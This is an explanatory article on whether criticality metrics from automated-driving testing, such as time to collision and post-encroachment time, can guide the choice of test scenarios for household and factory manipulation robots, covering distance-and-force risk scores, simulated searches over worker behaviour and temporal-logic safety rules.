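# Choosing test scenarios for manipulation robots with criticality metrics from automated driving

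## How automated driving measures critical situations

Developers have to test robots that grasp, carry, pour and hand over objects before people can safely share a kitchen or a factory floor with them. A household robot can meet more arrangements of objects, people, furniture and spoken requests than anyone could test, so developers have to choose which ones to try. Developers of automated vehicles faced a similar problem earlier, and one of their solutions was the criticality metric, a function that scores how dangerous a traffic situation is, usually from one aspect such as distance or time. They use these scores to judge test drives, to select scenarios worth keeping and to argue that their testing covered enough. Whether the scores could serve the same purposes for robots depends on what they measure on the road.

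### Robots that handle objects, and how developers test them

A manipulation agent is a robot, with its control software, that changes its surroundings by grasping, moving or using objects. In much current research, the software is a policy, a learned program that turns camera images, the robot's state and often an instruction into movements. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) writes a policy as π(Aₜ | oₜ), the probability of a chunk Aₜ of the next H actions given the observation oₜ. The observation contains the camera images at time t, the instruction and the robot's readings of its own position. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy built on a large model pretrained on images and text.

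The instruction is one of the inputs, so a tester might also vary its wording. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) names several other factors, including camera viewpoints, table heights and the starting positions of robot and objects. Ten such factors with five values each would give 5¹⁰ combinations, about 9.8 million. At one minute per trial, a single robot would need more than 18 years to run each combination once. The paper reports a little over 700 real trials for each of three tasks.

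Simulation partly removes this limit. According to the simulation benchmark *X2Real* (2026), the number of available robots and test rooms limits real-world testing. Simulated objects, by contrast, cost little. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) used around 120 real objects, most of them toy kitchen items, and more than 2,100 further objects from a simulated collection. However, simulated scenes look different from real ones, and simulated contact behaves differently. *PolaRiS* (2025) argues that manipulation needs especially realistic simulators because the policy interacts so closely with its environment.

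Even with a perfect simulator, developers would still have to choose which tests to run. In *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, a review of 86 papers, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021) call the number of possible driving scenarios "virtually infinite" and consider it infeasible to prove safety by driving more test miles. They ask which tests a developer with a faithful simulator should select, how to derive them, and how to reason about coverage.

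### Scenes, scenarios and criticality

In automated driving, a scene usually means a snapshot of the road, the movable objects, the actors and the relations among them. A scenario is a sequence of scenes over time. For example, a scenario might begin with a scene in which a car is 20 metres behind a lorry, and continue as the lorry brakes and the car closes in and swerves. Engineers describe scenarios at different levels of detail. A functional scenario describes the situation in words, such as "car turns left across oncoming traffic". A logical scenario adds parameters with ranges, such as the speed of the oncoming car. Once a tester fixes a value for every parameter, a simulator can run the scenario.

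A scenario catalog is an organised collection of scenario types and parameter ranges from which testers choose tests. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions for which the developers designed the system, such as motorways in dry weather. Coverage is the share of a defined set of situations, parameter values or combinations that the tests have exercised. It can only be measured against such a set, and Zhang and colleagues know of no method that defines an ODD completely.

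Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2022) note in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* that both researchers and industry use the term "criticality" ambiguously. They adopt the definition "the combined risk of the involved actors when the traffic situation is continued". This definition concerns what could follow from a situation, so a scenario with no contact between the actors can still be highly critical. Risk in the automotive standards combines the probability of harm with its severity, so a full measure of criticality would have to include both. Harm in those standards means injury or damage to people's health, so a broken glass on a kitchen floor would count only because it might cut someone.

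No single formula captures all of that. Westhofen and colleagues therefore treat a criticality metric as a function that measures some aspect of criticality:

κ : S × ℝ⁺ → O

Here S is the set of traffic scenes, ℝ⁺ supplies the point in time, and O is the scale of the result, which might be seconds, metres per second squared or a probability. The scale may include infinity. (A mathematician reserves the word "metric" for a distance between two elements of a set; the usage here comes from software engineering.)

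A metric of this kind scores one moment. To score a whole scenario, a tester has to aggregate the values over time, for example by taking the worst one or by adding up the time the score spent beyond a threshold. Two test drives may both reach a worst value of 1.4 seconds on a time-based metric, one for a fifth of a second and the other for three seconds. Only the worst-value method ranks them equal. Westhofen and colleagues say that nobody can yet name an optimal way to aggregate, and that finding one requires comparative experiments.

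### Time to collision and required deceleration

Time to collision, or TTC, is still the most used criticality metric, according to *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026). For two actors A₁ and A₂ with predicted positions p₁ and p₂, and with d as the distance between those positions, it is

TTC(A₁, A₂, t) is the smallest s ≥ 0 for which d(p₁(t + s), p₂(t + s)) = 0, or ∞ if no such s exists.

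The predicted positions come from a motion model, and the simplest model lets everyone carry on at constant speed. For one car behind another in the same lane, the formula then shrinks to the gap divided by the closing speed. Take a car at 25 m/s (90 km/h) that follows another at 20 m/s (72 km/h) with a gap of 20 metres. The closing speed is 5 m/s, so

TTC = 20 m ÷ 5 m/s = 4 s.

Whether four seconds is dangerous depends on the threshold. *Criticality Metrics* (Westhofen, 2026), the online supplement to the review, collects the thresholds that researchers have used for each metric. Its page *Time To Collision (TTC)* lists 1, 1.22, 1.5 and 3 seconds. The four seconds in the example is above all of these, so none of those researchers would have marked the situation as critical.

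Required deceleration expresses the same situation as an effort: how hard would the rear car have to brake to avoid a collision? A car that brakes at a constant rate b loses a closing speed Δv over a distance of Δv²/(2b). If the car in front keeps its speed, that distance may be at most the gap d, which gives

b = Δv² ÷ (2d) = 5² ÷ (2 × 20) = 0.625 m/s².

Westhofen reports a graded scale for this quantity. Values below 1 m/s² require only adaptation, and values of 6 m/s² or more mean emergency braking. The example falls in the mildest class, which is consistent with the TTC result.

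The two metrics do not always agree. If a car approaches a stationary queue at 25 m/s from 100 metres away, TTC is again 4 seconds, but the required deceleration is 25² ÷ 200, or 3.1 m/s², five times as much as before. A collision without braking would also involve 25 times the kinetic energy, since energy grows with the square of speed. TTC does not reflect this difference. *A General Measure of Collision Hazard in Traffic* (Antonsson, 2024) concludes from this and similar flaws that TTC is unsuitable as a general measure. Antonsson's company promotes a rival measure, but the calculation above supports the criticism that TTC ignores severity.

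The original pair of cars looks harmless by TTC and required deceleration, but not by a third metric, time headway. This is the time the rear car needs to reach the front car's current position, here 20 m ÷ 25 m/s, or 0.8 seconds. Germany recommends 1.8 seconds and fines drivers below 0.9, so the rear driver is committing an offence. The results differ because the TTC of 4 seconds assumes that the front car holds its speed. If the front car brakes at 6 m/s² and the rear car keeps its speed, they collide after about 1.9 seconds. The usefulness of TTC therefore depends on how well it predicts motion. For robots, the choice of prediction would presumably matter at least as much, because objects slip, tip and spill.

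### Crossing paths and post-encroachment time

TTC works for car following because both vehicles move along the same line, so the model always predicts a collision if the rear one is faster. At an intersection, TTC can miss a collision. For example, two cars may approach a crossing at right angles, both at 10 m/s, with their centres 20 and 22 metres from the point where their paths cross. They reach that point after 2.0 and 2.2 seconds. If the model treats each car as a point, the two points never coincide and TTC is infinite. Cars of ordinary size would crash, because the nose of the second car reaches the crossing point before the first car has cleared it.

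A tester can fix this particular case by giving the cars their true shapes. Westhofen and colleagues mention that remedy, along with a model that calculates several possible trajectories for each car. But a car that misses another by half a second still has an infinite TTC under constant speeds, however frightening the near miss. TTC can also jump from a few seconds to infinity when a slight change in the other car's direction removes the predicted collision, although the danger has hardly changed.

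Post-encroachment time, or PET, avoids the prediction altogether. It needs a conflict area, the patch of road that both paths cross. If A₁ passes first,

PET(A₁, A₂) = the time at which A₂ enters the area − the time at which A₁ leaves it.

If the first car leaves the area 3.0 seconds into a recording and the second enters at 4.2 seconds, PET is 1.2 seconds. This is critical under the 1.5-second threshold found in the literature, but not under the 1-second threshold also found there. *PRISA* (2026), a system that monitors intersections with laser sensors, follows the usual practice of using TTC for rear-end conflicts and PET for crossing paths.

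PET also has gaps. A tester can calculate it only after both cars have passed, and it is undefined if both are in the conflict area at the same time. If a driver brakes hard to a stop just before the area and then moves off again, PET may be large despite a very near miss. Predictive versions compare the times at which the two cars are expected to reach the point where their paths cross. For the right-angle example above, such a metric gives 0.2 seconds, whereas TTC gave infinity.

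Because every metric has a blind spot of this sort, Westhofen and colleagues recommend choosing a set of metrics for each application. They demonstrate this on a left turn across oncoming traffic, starting with 43 metrics. They list seven requirements, rank them by importance, and discard the metrics that fail. This removes the metrics designed for pedestrians and those designed for following a car on a motorway. It also removes TTC and every metric derived from it that needs a predicted collision, since in this scenario the prediction may not last long enough to be useful. Fourteen metrics remain, including PET, required acceleration and several estimates of collision probability. The procedure makes the choice explicit, but Westhofen and colleagues based many of the ratings on their own expert judgement because they found no published evidence.

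A formula can also combine several metrics. The review describes one that uses the required acceleration only when two cars would reach the crossing point at nearly the same time, and returns zero otherwise. This excludes cases where the required acceleration alone might indicate hard braking even though the other car would be long gone from the crossing.

### Missed cases and false alarms

To compare sets of metrics, Westhofen and colleagues separate what is truly critical from what the metrics flag. Let C be the set of critical scenarios in some application, and F₁, F₂ and so on the sets that the individual metrics flag. The missed cases are then

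C \ (F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ …),

that is, the critical scenarios that no metric flagged. False alarms are the flagged scenarios outside C. Two rates summarise the result. Sensitivity is the share of critical scenarios that a metric flags, and specificity is the share of uncritical scenarios that it leaves alone.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 recorded scenarios, 20 of which are truly critical. A metric flags 50 scenarios, including 15 of the critical ones, so its sensitivity is 15/20, or 75%. The other 35 are false alarms among 980 uncritical scenarios, which gives a specificity of about 96%. Despite this high specificity, most of the flagged scenarios are harmless because critical ones are so rare. If the developer adds a second metric that finds three of the five missed scenarios and raises 30 new false alarms, sensitivity rises to 90% and the number of false alarms rises to 65.

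The second metric helped only because it caught different cases, which not every additional metric does. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compared how metrics rank the objects around a car in recorded city traffic. Every pair of established metrics correlated at 0.69 or more, but a new measure of the effort needed to evade sideways correlated with TTC, required deceleration and time headway at less than 0.15. Adding one metric of a different kind can therefore provide much more information than adding several that all start from the gap ahead and the closing speed, which may provide little beyond what one of them already does.

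The scheme requires knowing the set C. In road traffic, crash records and expert judgement can partly determine it. For a robot that is supposed to touch things, it is much less clear who would define the set or by what rule.

### From roadside observers to vehicle tests

These measures predate automated driving by decades. Road-safety researchers developed them as surrogate safety measures, which are recorded in place of accidents. They needed a substitute because crashes at any one place are too rare to support reliable statistics, and by the time enough have happened, the place has often changed.

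In *Traffic conflict characteristics*, Perkins and Harris (1968) of General Motors proposed counting traffic conflicts. According to *The Malmö Study* (Grayson, Hydén and colleagues, 1984), they defined more than twenty types of conflict and recognised them by evasive actions such as braking or swerving. An observer by the road could count these with a clipboard. But brake lights come on in ordinary braking as well as in emergencies, so the count mixed trivial events with serious ones.

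In *Near-miss determination through use of a scale of danger*, Hayward (1972) replaced the yes-or-no judgement of near misses with a scale based on time to collision (TTC), the time left until two vehicles would collide if they kept their speeds and paths. Christer Hydén's time to accident is the TTC at the moment when someone first takes evasive action, which yields one number per event. Allen, Shin and Cooper (1978), in *Analysis of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions*, introduced post-encroachment time for paths that cross.

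Researchers were slower to agree on a definition of a conflict than to develop measures for it. A workshop in Oslo in 1977 defined a conflict in general terms as an observable situation in which road users come so close that a collision is imminent unless someone changes course or speed. Yet in the summer of 1983, teams from several countries used quite different techniques to observe the same three intersections in Malmö. The Swedish and Finnish teams estimated TTC, the Canadians estimated PET, and several others interpreted evasive manoeuvres. Grayson and colleagues observed that the choice of definition seemed to depend largely on the purpose of the investigation.

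Software then began to do the observers' work. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) reported on a prototype that analyses conflicts in simulated vehicle trajectories, using data from four vendors' traffic simulators. It was a short step from finding near-collisions in simulated traffic to testing a simulated automated vehicle. Evidence that such measures predict real crashes is mixed, but they give researchers far more events to study than crashes alone.

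Hayward's generation wanted to know whether an intersection was dangerous for the people who drove through it, whereas a developer of automated vehicles wants to know whether one vehicle behaves safely. Thresholds from studies of human drivers may mislead the developer. Westhofen and colleagues give the example of time to brake, the time left before braking can no longer prevent a collision. Human drivers facing a hazard mostly brake, so a value of zero is alarming. An automated vehicle might still steer clear at the last second, which people seldom do, so the same value indicates less danger.

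### What testers do with the scores

Developers put criticality metrics to three uses in testing, and each makes different demands on them.

The most direct use of criticality metrics is to score a run. After a test drive or simulation, the tester calculates one or more metrics and compares them with pass-or-fail limits derived from the safety goals. These limits must be defensible, and for some metrics the literature offers none. A graded score distinguishes a run that went well from one that merely ended without a crash. Robot tests need this distinction too. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, shows a run that counts as a success even though the robot had earlier released a milk jug too soon and missed the bin. A success rate alone does not show this error. A criticality score might, if someone can say what it should measure when the danger is a falling jug.

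To fill a catalog, the developer computes metrics over large sets of recorded driving and keeps the scenarios that score as critical. High sensitivity matters most here, since a false alarm only takes up a reviewer's time, while a missed scenario never reaches the catalog. Metrics also help choose parameter values within a known type of scenario. In the left-turn example, the tester samples the two parameters evenly, simulates each combination, fits a regression model to the resulting scores, and searches the model for the most critical combinations. Either way, the catalog omits critical scenarios that its metrics fail to detect. Westhofen and colleagues warn that a motorway catalog filtered by TTC alone is unlikely to contain every critical scenario.

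Metrics must meet the strictest requirements when they are used to argue coverage, because a developer who wants to persuade a regulator has to show that the tests reached enough of the situations that matter, with numbers that outsiders can reproduce. Foretellix's *Introduction to Safety Metrics*, the documentation of a commercial test tool, lists TTC and required deceleration both as performance indicators and as items for coverage. A team might divide TTC into ranges and check that its left-turn tests produced values in each, including the range below one second. That is useful evidence about left turns, but not about types of scenario missing from the catalog. Tests can also fill every TTC range and still include any number of crossing conflicts for which TTC was infinite.

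## The case for distance, speed and contact force

The most direct way to adapt time to collision and similar metrics to robots is to replace the other car with a person. A tester measures the distance between the person and the robot, the robot's speed, and the contact force if they touch, then combines these into one number. A search program looks for human behavior that raises this number. Most of this work concerns factories, where laser scanners, speed limits and collision detection partly replace the fences that kept workers away from robot arms.

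### A danger index for robot arms

One early score of this kind served to steer a robot rather than to test it. Kulić and Croft (2006), in *Real time safety for human robot interaction*, calculate a danger index from factors that affect the force of a possible collision. When the index passes a threshold, the robot leaves its planned path and moves away from the person. Kulić (2005), in *Safety for Human-Robot Interaction*, a doctoral thesis that contains a version of the same method, gives the formula in full:

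danger index = distance factor × speed factor × inertia factor

The software calculates it for the point on each robot link that is closest to the person. If s is the distance from that point to the person, and v is the speed at which the two approach each other, then

distance factor = ((1/s − 1/sₘₐₓ) ÷ (1/sₘᵢₙ − 1/sₘₐₓ))², or 0 beyond sₘₐₓ

speed factor = ((v − vₘᵢₙ) ÷ (vₘₐₓ − vₘᵢₙ))², or 0 below vₘᵢₙ

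The inertia factor is the arm's effective inertia at that point divided by the highest value the designer considers safe. Each factor reaches 1 at its safety limit.

For experiments with a real arm, Kulić set sₘᵢₙ to 0.6 m, sₘₐₓ to 1 m, the speed range to −0.5 to 0.5 m/s and the inertia factor to 1. If the arm and a hand are 0.65 m apart and approaching each other at 0.25 m/s, the distance factor is about 0.65 and the speed factor 0.56, so the index is 0.37. This is above the threshold of 0.3, so the robot retreats. At 0.8 m and the same speed, the index is 0.08 and the robot continues its motion. In one trial, a person raised both hands towards the arm as it came down to the table, and the arm moved up and away.

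The danger index uses the same inputs as time to collision (TTC), but it behaves differently when the robot and the person are not getting closer. If the robot stands still 0.6 m from a person, TTC is infinite, while the danger index is 0.25. The index falls to zero only when the robot moves away at 0.5 m/s or more.

Kulić multiplied the factors instead of adding them so that the index would be zero unless every condition for a harmful impact was present. With a sum, a heavy arm would score as dangerous even across the room from a person, and the robot would keep avoiding people who were in no danger. A tester who is only looking for scenarios to examine, for example to fill a catalog, can tolerate more false alarms.

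### Separation distances and contact limits

For factories, the usual safety reference has been ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. It describes two kinds of protection, one that limits how close the robot can get to a person and one that limits how hard it can make contact.

Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot has to stop before a person can reach it, so the distance it needs depends on how fast both can move and how long it takes to stop. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) follows another ISO standard in assuming that no part of the body approaches the robot faster than 1.6 m/s. If a robot needs half a second to detect a person and stop, the person can cover 0.8 m in that time. A robot approaching at 1 m/s covers up to another 0.5 m,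 so it has to react at a distance of about 1.3 m, plus a margin for measurement errors.

Under power and force limiting, the robot may touch people as long as the contact stays below the limits for the body part it touches. Different limits apply to the impact, which Thumm and colleagues count as the first half second, and to any clamping that follows.

The second edition of ISO 10218-2, the standard for industrial robot applications (ISO, 2025), incorporates most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066. The method for calculating separation distance is now in a normative annex, which sets requirements, while the contact limits are in an informative annex, which offers guidance. The new edition also avoids the term "collaborative robot". Only an application can be collaborative, and the application includes the workpiece and the task program as well as the arm.

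The standard covers workplaces with working adults and excludes household products, service robots that the public can approach, and loads such as molten metal or acid. A developer of kitchen robots can use its limits as a starting point but cannot claim that the standard covers a home with children.

### One scale from approach to impact

Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021), in *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation*, turn these quantities into a score for testing. They wanted something that a program could calculate in every simulation step, and the usual risk measures in safety standards rest on human judgement. Their risk metric r has three cases:

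- r = 0 if the robot is slower than a critical speed, typically 250 mm/s
- r = e^(−d) if the robot is at or above that speed and at a distance of d metres from the person
- r = 1 + F/Fₘₐₓ if the robot is at or above that speed and touches the person with force F, where Fₘₐₓ is the limit for that part of the body

| Situation | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Robot at 0.2 m/s, any distance or contact | below the critical speed | 0 |
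| Robot at 0.5 m/s, 2 m away | e^(−2) | 0.14 |
| Robot at 0.5 m/s, 0.2 m away | e^(−0.2) | 0.82 |
| Robot at 0.5 m/s, contact at half the force limit | 1 + 0.5 | 1.5 |

The 1 in the last case puts distance and force on a single scale. The score rises to 1 as the distance shrinks to zero, then rises further with the force, so any contact above the critical speed scores higher than any near miss. A run's score is the highest that occurred in it. The user chooses the threshold at which a run counts as unsafe. With a threshold of 1, every contact above the critical speed is unsafe, and with a threshold of 2, only collisions above the force limit are.

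The score omits several things that Kulić's index includes. Before contact, the score is the same whether the robot moves at 0.3 or 1.5 m/s, and whether it moves toward the person or away. The score uses the speed of the fastest joint, even if the part of the robot near the person hardly moves.

### Searching over worker behavior

A score of this kind is applied to simulated runs, and if the worker in those runs follows every procedure, a badly placed laser scanner may never cause a collision. Huck and colleagues therefore treat testing as a search for worker behavior that leads to an unsafe state. A behavior consists of a sequence of actions and the parameters that set how the worker performs them.

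In the example, a worker fetches parts from a storage station and puts them down in front of a robot arm, while a driverless cart carries the finished parts away. The worker has four actions: walk to the other station, pick up, wait and put down. A normal cycle has six steps, which are walk, pick up, wait, walk, put down and wait. With four options for each step, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 possible sequences. There are also three parameters, the walking speed and the two coordinates at which the worker puts down the part. With five values for each parameter, the number of behaviors is 4,096 × 5³ = 512,000.

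The program first rejects impossible sequences, such as those in which the worker puts down a part without having picked one up, by tracking where the worker and the part are. This leaves 266 sequences.

It then sorts these by their distance from the normal cycle, counted in basic errors. A basic error inserts an action, omits one, replaces one with another or swaps two neighbours. Spelling checkers use a similar measure to compare words. A worker who puts the part down after the last wait instead of before it is one error away from normal. The sorting reflects the assumption that most real mistakes are small departures from routine, so a limited budget should go to these first.

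Next, the simulator runs the sequences in this order with normal walking speed and placement to give each a first score. In the last phase, an optimiser takes the sequences not yet found unsafe and varies their parameters to raise the score. It uses the Nelder–Mead method, which chooses each new trial by comparing earlier scores and needs no gradient. For example, a worker who skips the wait might be safe at normal pace but walk into the cart when hurrying, which only this phase would reveal.

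### How much the score helps

To test the search, Huck and colleagues built flaws into the simulated cell so that both the arm and the cart could hit a worker who departed from the normal cycle. They set the threshold at 1.7, or 70% of the force limit, and counted the sequences that exceeded it. They compared two versions of the guided search with a random one. One version optimises the sequences strictly in order of their first scores, and the other draws them at random with probabilities proportional to those scores. The averages over ten searches each were:

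| Search method | Hazardous sequences found in 300 runs | In 500 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 17.2 | 26.7 |
| Highest score first | 16.9 | 34.0 |
| Drawn in proportion to score | 11.9 | 23.7 |

With 500 runs, even the worst search that took the highest scores first found more than the best random search. With 300 runs it did not find more, but the sequences it found were closer to the normal cycle, averaging 2.6 errors against 3.0. The budget probably explains the difference, since 500 runs were enough to try all 266 sequences and leave 234 runs for optimisation, while 300 runs covered only 180 sequences and left 120.

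The random search also drew from the 266 feasible sequences, so all three methods benefited equally from the check that removed 94% of the original 4,096. That check uses no danger score. The score and the sorting added about a quarter more hazardous sequences at the larger budget and none at the smaller.

An earlier experiment shows a larger benefit. In *Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2020), a simulated worker performed eight actions in a row, each combining one of five walking movements with one of six upper-body postures. This allows 30⁸, or about 656 billion, sequences. The score combined distance and speed, and a tree search learned which movements raised it. The robot cell had one flaw at a time, such as a missing piece of fence. Within 200 attempts, random search found the first two flaws in three of ten trials each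 and the third in eight of ten. Both versions of the tree search found each flaw in at least eight of ten trials.

Guiding the search seems to help most where hazards are rare. Random search did nearly as well as the tree search on the flaw that was easiest to hit. There was also less room for improvement in the 2021 cell, where even a random search of 500 runs found about 10% of the feasible sequences to be hazardous.

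*Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Automation Systems* (Huck, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2022) shows the same pattern. It compared tree search and random search in two simulated cells, using the risk metric from 2021. Tree search did better in the cell with few unsafe sequences, and random search in the one with many. A third method, which works in two layers and puts a formal model before the simulation, beat both in each cell.

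The first layer describes the worker and robot as simple machines that change state when an event occurs, such as a button press or a step into the robot's area. A collision counts as possible whenever the worker is in the shared area and the robot is active. Huck and colleagues apply an algorithm from control theory that is normally used to find ways to steer a system toward its goals. They set collision as the goal, so the algorithm returns every behavior that can lead to one. Because the model deliberately omits durations, it cannot be used to check whether the robot stops in time, so the results include cases where it might not.

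The second layer simulates the action sequences that the first layer produced. Each sequence specifies only the worker's actions, and the simulation determines the robot's reactions, using realistic stopping times. In one of the 22 sequences for the simpler cell, the worker starts the robot in a mode that overrides the safety stop, fetches a part and reaches into the robot's area to put it down. The risk metric then measures how severe the resulting collision is.

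Comparing the layers shows how many unsafe behaviors the formal model missed and how many of its alarms were false. In the simpler cell, the layers agreed on 22 unsafe behaviors and the model missed one. In the more complex cell, they agreed on 44, the model missed 11 that simulation had found, and 39 of the behaviors it flagged proved harmless. The model's sensitivity in the complex cell was 80% at most, since the simulation may also have missed some unsafe behaviors. The model did not include elbows, so it missed a case in which the worker leans over the workpiece, presses the start button with an elbow and gets hit on the head by the robot.

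These are counts of sequences, and Huck and colleagues point out that several sequences may be variations of one hazard. A developer who finds 34 hazardous sequences may have found only two flaws.

The searches of 2020 and 2021 also assume that the robot responds in the same way to the same human behavior. This is reasonable for a pre-programmed arm in a factory, but much less so for a learned policy, whose response may change with the lighting. In *Collaborative AI Needs Stronger Assurances Driven by Risks*, Adigun, Camilli and colleagues (2021) therefore use the distance between person and robot as the target of a search that varies the surroundings. Their simulated robot relies on a learned vision component to detect objects and the operator's hands. In one case, the search found a violation of the safety distance after raising the conveyor belt's speed from 0.1 to 0.5 m/s. The two kinds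 of search could be combined, but this would make the search space even larger.

### Where the person looks, and for how long

A person looking away from a robot may be in much more danger than someone at the same distance who is watching it. According to Kulić's thesis, most accidents with industrial robots happen when the operator is unaware of the robot's motion. Kulić therefore multiplies the danger index by a factor that rises from 1 to 3 as the person's head turns away from the robot. The factor has no effect when the person is so far away that the index is zero.

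Katranis, Plahl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach*, add instead. They calculate three indicators between 0 and 1:

- The distance indicator is 1 at or below the minimum safe distance, falls exponentially beyond it, and is 0 outside the robot's reach.
- The velocity indicator gives three quarters of its weight to the robot's speed and one quarter to its direction. An arm at top speed still scores 0.75 when it moves straight away from the person, partly because a fast robot might drop what it is holding.
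- The head indicator is 0 when the person faces the robot and reaches about 1 when the head has turned by 90 degrees.

The total is a weighted average in which the head counts double:

total = (distance + velocity + 2 × head) ÷ 4

It applies only when the robot is within reach of the person and moves faster than a minimum speed, usually 250 mm/s. (The printed condition has the inequality for distance the wrong way round, which would contradict the distance formula.)

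Katranis and colleagues justify the double weight by noting that only one of the three indicators concerns the human. This argument is about balance between the indicators and doesn't address injuries. Under the formula, a person who faces the robot can never score above 0.5, even at the minimum distance from an arm at full speed, while a person who looks away scores at least about 0.5 anywhere within reach, even if the arm is barely above the minimum speed and moving away. A search guided by this total would tend to find scenarios with distracted workers before it found close calls.

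The case study compares two recorded handovers, in which an arm brings an object to a person. One is a normal handover, and in the other the person stands closer from the start and looks away. The robot moves in the same way both times, so the velocity indicator is nearly identical and peaks at about 0.55. The head indicator is near zero in one recording and near its maximum in the other. This difference is limited evidence for the indicator's usefulness, because the operator's distraction is a large part of what makes the second recording dangerous.

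The distance indicator is more instructive because the two recordings differ in how long it stays at its maximum. It reaches that maximum in both, since nobody can take an object from a robot without coming close to it. The method that Huck and colleagues use keeps only the highest value of a run, so it would rank the two handovers as equal on distance. Measuring the time spent at the maximum distinguishes them. Whether the score can be used to recognise a normal handover therefore depends on how it is aggregated over time, which Westhofen and colleagues left open for driving. A single pair of recordings is not enough to determine how long is too long, and a slow or frail person may need more time to take a cup without being in any danger.

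### Slow robots and dangerous objects

The critical speed is the weakest part of these scores. Below it, the risk metric of Huck and colleagues is zero regardless of contact force. A robot therefore scores zero if it moves a kitchen knife past someone's face at 200 mm/s, slowly pours boiling water over a hand, or slowly presses a hand against a table.

The 250 mm/s speed comes from the industrial standards, and it is disputed there too. Working from the final draft of the 2025 edition, Thumm and colleagues describe a reduced-speed mode that treats any contact below this speed as safe. They object that heavy robots can exceed the force limits at that speed, and that the rule suits only blunt shapes. They also cite experiments in which the safe contact force was up to 20 times higher for people who could move freely than for people the robot had clamped. A score of 1.5 may therefore describe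 a harmless bump or a painful squeeze, depending on what is behind the person. Other tests they cite found the ISO limits for clamping too high to prevent skin damage from sharp edges.

A tester could fix some of this. Thumm and colleagues calculate whether the robot could clamp a given body part, and compare the arm's kinetic energy with a limit that depends on the type of contact and the shape of the robot part. The same limits could replace Fₘₐₓ in the risk metric. The tester could also set the critical speed to zero whenever the gripper holds something sharp or hot. But the simulation would then have to model what the robot is holding and how it can hurt someone, and the score would no longer depend only on distance, speed and force.

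ISO contrasts a small harmful payload, such as a hot metal bolt, with a large harmless one, such as a box of paper tissues, but the scores do not reflect this difference. They also leave out damage that involves no person, although a household robot will probably spill or break things much more often than it hits someone on the head. If a robot drops a full jug three metres from the nearest person, the risk metric is e^(−3), or about 0.05, the same as if the robot had kept hold of the jug.

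### What a ranking needs

Despite this criticism, the score may be good enough for a search. Huck and colleagues call it a simplified heuristic, whereas much of the criticism treats it as a measurement of danger. A search uses the score to choose which of two runs to develop further, so the score only has to rank them in a useful order.

In the formula e^(−d), the score falls to about a third of its value with each extra metre, and no injury data support that rate. If Huck and colleagues had measured in feet, a pass at 0.2 m would score 0.52 instead of 0.82, and a pass at 2 m would score 0.001 instead of 0.14. The ranking would not change, so a search that always takes the highest score first would try the sequences in the same order, and the Nelder–Mead comparisons between near misses would give the same results.

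This does not hold for every method. A search that draws sequences in proportion to their scores would pick the closer pass six times as often with metres and about 370 times as often with feet. This method did worst in the 2021 experiment, which Huck and colleagues attribute to runs wasted on low-risk sequences. A steeper distance scale might have improved it. Tree search also depends on the size of the scores, because it learns from them as rewards. Katranis and colleagues tie their distance scale to the minimum safe distance and the robot's reach, which is less arbitrary, but they still have to choose how steeply the score falls.

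A ranking also fails where all the scores are equal. The slow knife and a robot at rest in an empty room both score zero, so the search does not favor the knife scenario for further development. For hazards below the critical speed, the search is no better than random search, and the threshold would not flag such a hazard even if the search found one by chance.

Testers could measure directly whether the order is useful above that speed. Huck and colleagues suggest a comparison with exhaustive search, which they had not done because of the computing time. Their 266 feasible sequences, with five values for each of three parameters, make 33,250 runs. The 2022 study reports about half an hour for 500 runs, so at that rate the full set would take about 33 hours on one machine. A tester would then know how many of the hazardous sequences on that grid each method had found.

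This argument supports using the metric only to select tests. A developer who declares a robot safe because no run exceeded 1.7 is relying on the value itself, which depends on the force limit, the critical speed and the model of the worker. Huck and colleagues write that their method can find violations but cannot guarantee safety, and a hazard that the simulation does not represent will not appear in any run.

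## The case for safety rules and damage

A score built from distance, speed and contact force barely changes when a robot drops a jug, because it doesn't include what the robot is handling. A second approach is based on the idea that the danger in manipulation depends on what the robot touches, how hard, and in what order. A grip that does nothing to a walnut can crush an egg. A robot that handles raw chicken and then a clean bowl contaminates the bowl, but the reverse order would be harmless. Testers can measure this danger by writing explicit rules and recording when a robot breaks them, or by estimating how much damage the robot does.

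### Rules about the order of events

In *SAFEMANIP*, Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026) use their software, SafeManip, to check simulated runs against 20 safety rules in eight categories, including grasp stability, cross-contamination and safe access to cabinets and appliances. They drew on a US manual on workplace hazards and the US food code to choose the categories.

The rules refer to predicates, statements that are either true or false at a given moment. The simulator tracks the position and speed of every object and lists all contacts, so the software can evaluate each predicate 20 times a second. For example, the robot counts as holding an object if at least two parts of its fingers touch the object and the gripper has closed beyond a set point. Both conditions must last for five steps, or a quarter of a second, so that a stray touch does not count as a grasp.

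Other predicates depend on what an object is. For these, Huang and colleagues built ManipVerse, an ontology, or structured list, of 262 kinds of objects and fixtures with 60 properties such as "fragile", "raw" and "microwavable". A rule about raw food then applies to every raw item without naming each one. Some properties come from the simulator's data and some from simple deductions, such as that uncooked meat is raw. A language model suggested others, which the researchers checked.

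A rule about order has to connect predicates at different times, which ordinary logic cannot do. Linear temporal logic over finite traces (LTLf) can. A trace is the sequence of steps in a run, with the predicates that are true at each step. LTLf keeps the usual "and", "or", "not" and "if … then" (→) and adds operators for time:

- ○p: p is true at the next step
- □p: p is true at every step from now to the end of the run
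- ◇p: p is true now or at some later step of the run
- p U q ("p until q"): q becomes true at some point, and p is true at every step before that

The rule □(ReachIn → FixOpen), for instance, requires the door of a cabinet or appliance to be fully open whenever the gripper reaches in. A run breaks the rule if the gripper goes in while the door is half open, whatever happens afterwards.

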